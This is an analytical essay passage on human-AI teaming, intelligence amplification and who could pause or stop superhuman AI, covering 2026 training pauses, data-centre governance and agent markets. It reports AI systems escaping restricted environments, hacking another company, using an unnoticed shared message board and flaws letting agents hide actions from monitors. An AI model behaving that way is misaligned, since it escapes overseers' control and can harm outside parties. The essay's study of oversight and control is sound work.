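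Adding a person can make a good system worse. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 cases in 100 correctly and an AI system gets 90 right. The doctor reads the AI's answers and changes 15 of them, correcting 5 mistakes but spoiling 10 right answers. Together they get 85, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. This matches the pattern in the 2024 review, where combining humans with AI improved performance when the humans had been better alone and reduced it when the AI had been.

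The newer evidence mainly concerns generative AI and shows much the same result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it, which is a useful improvement but well within the normal human range.

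Humans and AI together performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Only 171 of the comparisons could test this, because most experiments never measured the AI by itself. Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. The review also covers only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to appear, so many of them probably tested models that are now well out of date.

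People gained most from AI when the AI was better than they were. Newer models should therefore raise people's performance further, but mainly by bringing it closer to what the models can do alone. People and AI together also tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. This fits Licklider's idea of a partnership, though the experiments with divided work may have differed in other ways.

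*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a software company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. It counted pull requests, the sets of code changes that developers submit for review. Developers doubled their number of pull requests, but only after using the tools for about nine months.

Developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The gain also began when each developer started using AI, and had little to do with the date of the order. Some of it may have come from longer hours, since developers were active on about one more day a month and did 11 per cent of their work outside office hours, up from 7 per cent. The data also can't show whether the extra repairs fixed old faults or faults that AI had introduced.

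More code doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check the result and persuade others to use it.

The gap between how well a model does on written tests and what its user can do is even larger in physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Some could use language models, which already did better than experts on written tests of such work, and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with models and 7 per cent of those without completed the core series, so the models made no clear difference.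 The group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but these differences could also have been chance. Novices may not know what to ask, and a correct written answer can't give them manual skill. Newer models might help more.

By Engelbart's standard, a system amplifies a person's intelligence only if she comes to understand more, and AI can hinder that understanding. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in mathematics practice than students who had no chatbot, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

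### Whether the person or the machine sets the limit

Of the three methods, only AI assistance comes close to superhuman ability across many domains. An ordinary person with a current model can translate dozens of languages, write software and get a fairly good answer to most questions in law or medicine, which is more than any unaided person can do. But nearly all of that range comes from the model. Implants have not yet matched a healthy voice or hand, and one round of embryo selection would produce only a slightly more able person. Repeated selection might go much further, but it remains theoretical.

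The pair's performance therefore depends mostly on the machine. On the tasks in the experiments, users would often have done better to accept the AI's answer unchanged. But someone else had already chosen those tasks and decided what counted as a good result, so the experiments did not test how well people choose goals, which is the role Licklider and Brin expected them to keep.

A person working with an AI limits the pair's speed whenever the AI has to wait for her approval. In August, Anthropic's monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's agents. At 10 bits per second, a person working without sleep could make at most about 27 million yes-or-no choices in a month, and she would have no time to read what she was approving.

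The mayor could leave most decisions to the machine and save her attention for a few large ones. She needs only 10 bits to choose among 1,024 plans for the reservoir, and her choice could still affect everyone in the valley. But she has to be able to tell a good plan from one that only looks good, and people already make some answers worse when they overrule an AI that is better at the task than they are.

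## Which route people could steer or stop

People would find it hard to stop or even slow superhuman intelligence. They would have to notice it coming in time to act, and someone would need the power to halt it. Whoever had that power might also use it to make the intelligence serve their own aims.

### Slow and fast transitions

In his September 2005 talk, Vinge described two speeds at which the Singularity might arrive. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people may disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake, it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, but he found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one because it might be beyond any rational planning. He thought a hard takeoff could start as a side effect of an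 innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race.

The data centre seems the most likely of the three routes to produce a hard takeoff. A company can copy software in minutes, whereas embryos take decades to grow up and someone has to install every networked valve and gauge. Nothing so far looks like a hard takeoff, and even METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed covers about a year. But the pace worried Amodei (2026), who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

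In November, Anthropic began experimenting with a delay in its research, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. That wait is more than three times as long as Vinge's hard takeoff. But the rule applies to only one company, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

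Amplification could be slow or fast, depending on the method. Embryo selection would give a government a generation's warning, while people who rely on AI assistance become more capable whenever the AI does.

### Amplified people and their evolved drives

Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) might favour a soft takeoff. He saw very good arguments that banning research was futile, so he looked for research worth encouraging. Thousands of people were already working on IA, many without thinking about the Singularity. Their tools could help researchers keep up as a runaway came closer, and the internet could let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow events and give advice. Vinge conceded that this might not slow the transition, but it could allow some thought and control during it.

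Amplified people can keep up with the machines only if they understand what the machines are doing, which was Engelbart's standard. An engineer who approves code she can't follow, for example, isn't keeping up. The same tools also help researchers build the next model sooner, so amplification could leave people less time to keep up.

Vinge's friend Mike Gannis had a different objection. In Vinge's paraphrase, human brains carry "millions of years of bloody baggage". Evolution gave people drives that may now be unnecessary and even suicidal, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Gannis said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

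Vinge accepted all of this except the last part, and suggested two ways to reduce the danger. The first was to strongly encourage public research on IA, since nobody could ban secret military research on it. The second was to let as many people as possible benefit from it, because he thought humanity as a whole was wiser than any one human. In 2010, he added that extreme amplification wouldn't be especially safe if it came abruptly, since people are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it could happen gradually.

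These replies rely on a balance of power and leave the drives unchanged. Thousands of slightly amplified people could restrain one who turned violent, but the balance would fail if one person were far ahead of everyone else or could build a weapon that the others couldn't stop.

Gannis's hopes for machines look doubtful too. AI companies train their models on human writing, which contains plenty of the same baggage. A machine can also do harm without evolved aggression. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test of their cybersecurity skills.

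Amplified people would be hard to notice, since they would look like anyone else and might just seem talented. They would also be hard to stop. A government could close clinics, and an AI company could cut off its service, which would return the mayor to her unaided abilities. But no one could switch off a person with a better brain, and few would think it right to try. Amplified people's aims would at least be human, though they might be the aims of one person or one army.

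### Data centres and the pauses of 2026

Large data centres are easy to detect and belong to a few companies, so Kryś and colleagues describe them as an attractive means of governing AI. In 2025, the largest training runs used well over 100 megawatts, enough electricity for about 80,000 households. A site's owner can shut down the chips, and a government can order the owner to do so or cut off the power. If a single model has worrying abilities, regulators also know what to test.

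Even a data centre's owner can see the building more easily than what happens inside it. According to thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI's models had access for months to what was in effect a shared message board, and the company detected this only after the attack on Hugging Face.

The best evidence that an operator can stop training is two pauses at OpenAI. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) describes the one announced in August, when the company stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest training run on hold for longer while it tested new safety controls on smaller runs. OpenAI acted alone, though its head, Sam Altman, said the industry needed shared safety standards.

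In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then fixed.

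The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that an earlier review by METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. These flaws matter because an owner can switch off only its own machines, which would not be enough if an agent had copied itself to someone else's.

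OpenAI chose to pause both times, so the pauses don't show that anyone could make an unwilling operator stop. They also didn't oblige rivals to pause. In August, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that companies had no formal agreement to pause or slow down.

Even a short pause sets a company back, and a long one could lose it the lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of a later delay at Anthropic, which put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a huge body of data. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival's time horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow by about 6 per cent during an 11-day pause,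 27 per cent during a six-week pause and eightfold in a year.

Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a pause has happened. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and nobody outside will see when it starts. Independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees could confirm that a company had stopped, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But only a government could force a company to stop if it refused.

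### Who would hold the switch

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if needed, Fortune (2026) reports. But after OpenAI paused training in September, President Trump told reporters that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

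In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a general stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants American law to require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project suggests that independent assessors enforce a limit on risk itself, such as less than 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit every month would run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. The group admits that its plan needs more preparation than simpler limits and may be hard to carry out well.

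Any such arrangement has to deal with the concentration of power. Whoever can switch off the AI systems in a data centre can also direct their work, and a government that can halt the data centre can probably seize it. The owner might use it to ruin competitors or influence elections, and people outside would have few ways to resist.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents competition as one protection against this concentration. But competition also makes it harder for a company to pause. A company without rivals could pause for as long as it liked, but it would be far more dangerous if it chose not to. Laws that slowed every company equally could preserve competition and still allow a pause, at least within one country.

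The people in charge might also give up control deliberately. Lotz describes a view among some Anthropic employees that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI, and disputes Axios' reporting on the subject. thezvi argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that AI companies have no better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. If people did hand over authority, the AI would pursue whatever aims it had learned in training, and an off switch would be useful only if someone was still willing and able to use it.

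### A market for agents

A network of agents owned by many companies might have no one who could pause it. If general intelligence emerged there without being recognised, as Tomašev and colleagues fear, nobody would have designed safeguards for the whole network.

The speed would depend partly on how easily businesses could replace human work with agents. If this remained difficult, the network would stay sparse and general intelligence would come later. If common standards made it almost effortless, the network could become complex faster than anyone could build safeguards.

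Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another in controlled markets, with four layers of protection:

- The market's own rules would require every agent to have an identity tied to a legal owner and to leave records that nobody can alter. Agents might have to deposit money before doing risky work, and lose it if they caused harm. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt trading when activity became dangerous.
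- Each agent would have to meet basic safety standards before it could enter, including a reliable way for authorised people to interrupt it.
- Independent overseers would watch for sudden jumps in collective ability and investigate failures.
- Laws and insurance would settle who pays for damage, and other rules would stop any group of agents or owners from gaining too much power.

They argue that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe and restrict what passes between agents more easily than they can interpret what happens inside one mind. This seems right if the agents use the market, but monitoring their exchanges helps less if most of the important reasoning happens inside a few very capable agents.

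The proposal also has to balance safety against usefulness. Tomašev and colleagues want to separate the market from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, with monitored gates between them. But agents are valuable because they affect the world, and harm could get out through every gate. People could check consequential actions, but there might be far too many to check, or the agents might manipulate the checkers. Safer agents might also cost more and lose business to less safe ones, unless customers would pay extra for a safety certificate.

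Digital Gaia would fit badly into this arrangement because its members are infrastructure. A reservoir gate could have a registered owner who would lose a deposit if the gate flooded a neighbour's field, but a gate separated from the river can't prevent floods.

### Resilience and the missing switch

People who favour dispersed systems see the lack of a central switch as an advantage. If thousands of people own the machines, no company or government can easily take them all over, and the system can survive the loss of any one site. Kryś and colleagues write that decentralised training could also give people and countries cheap, collectively owned models as an alternative to a few powerful suppliers. It could let owners of private data help train a model without handing the data over, as the hospitals with brain scans did.

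But a network that keeps working when some of its machines fail will also keep working when a government switches some of them off. Kryś and colleagues warn that fully decentralised training could leave "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". Such training would weaken governance that depends on finding and shutting down large sites, and would make rules based on the amount of computation in a training run harder to enforce.

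Kryś and colleagues don't think this makes control of computing power obsolete, because training still takes a great many chips and the largest companies can adopt the same methods. They therefore expect those companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. They also found in July 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised. Pluralis-8B, in 2026, doesn't seem to be fully decentralised either, since the company behind it could presumably have stopped the training run.

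A dispersed network can also be easier to capture than it looks. The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose needs some central enforcement, such as a directory of agents and a way to halt trading. They acknowledge that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, might take over these parts and disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Without central enforcement, a group of agents might gather enough computing power to dominate the rest.

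In the river basin, anyone with a spanner could disable one gauge, and the town could probably stop the whole network if every owner agreed. But people would have built houses on land that flooded before the network existed, and switching the network off during a storm might drown them.
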